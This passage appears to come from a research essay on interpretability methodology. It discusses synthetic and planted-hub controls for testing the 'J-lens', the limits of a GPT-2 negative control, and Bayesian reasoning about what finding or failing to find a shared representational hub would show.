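Ostrow and colleagues built such a control for the J-lens. They generated sequences from three hidden states, which persisted from one position to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The tokens revealed these states only some of the time, so a model had to remember them. Their theory predicted that the lens would rank the most persistent state first, because its effects last longest. The lens did so in every two-layer transformer they trained.

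In a second test, the states moved around a ring at different speeds. The lens should rank slower states higher, because their effects on successive tokens don't cancel out. It did so for every seed in the first layer and for all but one in the second. In a third test, where a token's meaning depended on the previous token, some of the lens's strongest directions represented other things, such as whether the current token revealed the hidden states. A researcher who didn't know how the data were made could mistake these for the contents of a hub.

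These experiments show that the lens can find directions of known strength, but not that it can find a hub. A persistent state could strongly and consistently affect the output through just one later computation, without being a hub. The synthetic model in which twelve tasks share an intermediate sum is a better control, provided that swaps confirm the tasks share it.

Researchers could do even better by planting a hub inside the chess model. They could mix the twelve synthetic tasks into its training data as a small share of the sequences, with their own tokens. If the measure then found the planted hub but none for facts about chess, the model's size and the quality of the measure would be less plausible explanations for the missing chess hub. Since the planted hub might be unusually easy to detect, researchers should vary the number of tasks that use the shared sum and find the smallest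 number at which the measure still detects the hub. They should also keep a chess model trained without the extra tasks, in case adding them changes how the model plays.

A negative control checks for false alarms. The LessWrong post treats GPT-2 as one because swaps never worked on it. But GPT-2 isn't known to lack a hub, and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the lens works poorly on models that small. The lens didn't fail completely, since it could still read the intermediate fact in 13 of the 22 questions, but the swaps may have used the wrong directions. A synthetic model whose tasks share no intermediate results is a better negative control, once swaps between its tasks have failed.

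### What presence and absence show

If a model trained without language has a hub, language isn't necessary for one. This doesn't show that the transformer architecture is sufficient, because the model also had structured data, a prediction objective, an optimiser and perhaps many tasks, and any of these might be necessary. If the architecture were sufficient, a hub would form whatever the data. The result also doesn't show what causes the hub in Claude, because text and chess could lead to similar structures for different reasons.

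If the test finds no hub, the model may be too small, its task may be too narrow, or the measure may have missed the hub. Failing to find a hub is therefore usually weaker evidence than finding one. In an invented example, the test would detect a hub in a chess model with probability 0.4 if architecture explains hubs and 0.1 if language does. The first probability is low because the model is small and the measure is imperfect, and the second is above zero because tests sometimes give false alarms.

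| Result | Probability if architecture is the cause | Probability if language is the cause | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test detects a hub | 0.4 | 0.1 | Architecture, 4 to 1 |
| Test detects no hub | 0.6 | 0.9 | Language, 1.5 to 1 |

A researcher who initially considered the two explanations equally likely would give architecture an 80% chance after finding a hub and a 40% chance after finding none. A better test would make both results equally informative. Suppose a larger model and a more sensitive measure raised the chance of finding a hub under the architectural explanation from 40% to 90%, while the chance under the other explanation stayed at 10%. Either result would then favour one explanation by 9 to 1.

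Repeating a weak test adds less evidence when the repeats can fail for the same reason. Three independent failures to find a hub would favour the language explanation by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. But three small models examined with the same lens aren't independent, because a flaw in the lens could cause all three failures.

The calculation also leaves out task diversity. A chess model that only predicts moves has a narrow task, so the diversity explanation might give the same 0.1 probability of detecting a hub as the language explanation. In that case, neither finding a hub nor failing to find one would help to distinguish the two explanations. A chess model trained on many kinds of question could distinguish them. If the probability of detecting a hub in that model is 0.4 under the diversity explanation and still 0.1 under the language explanation, finding one favours diversity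 by 4 to 1. This makes it the best choice for researchers who can train only one new kind of control model.
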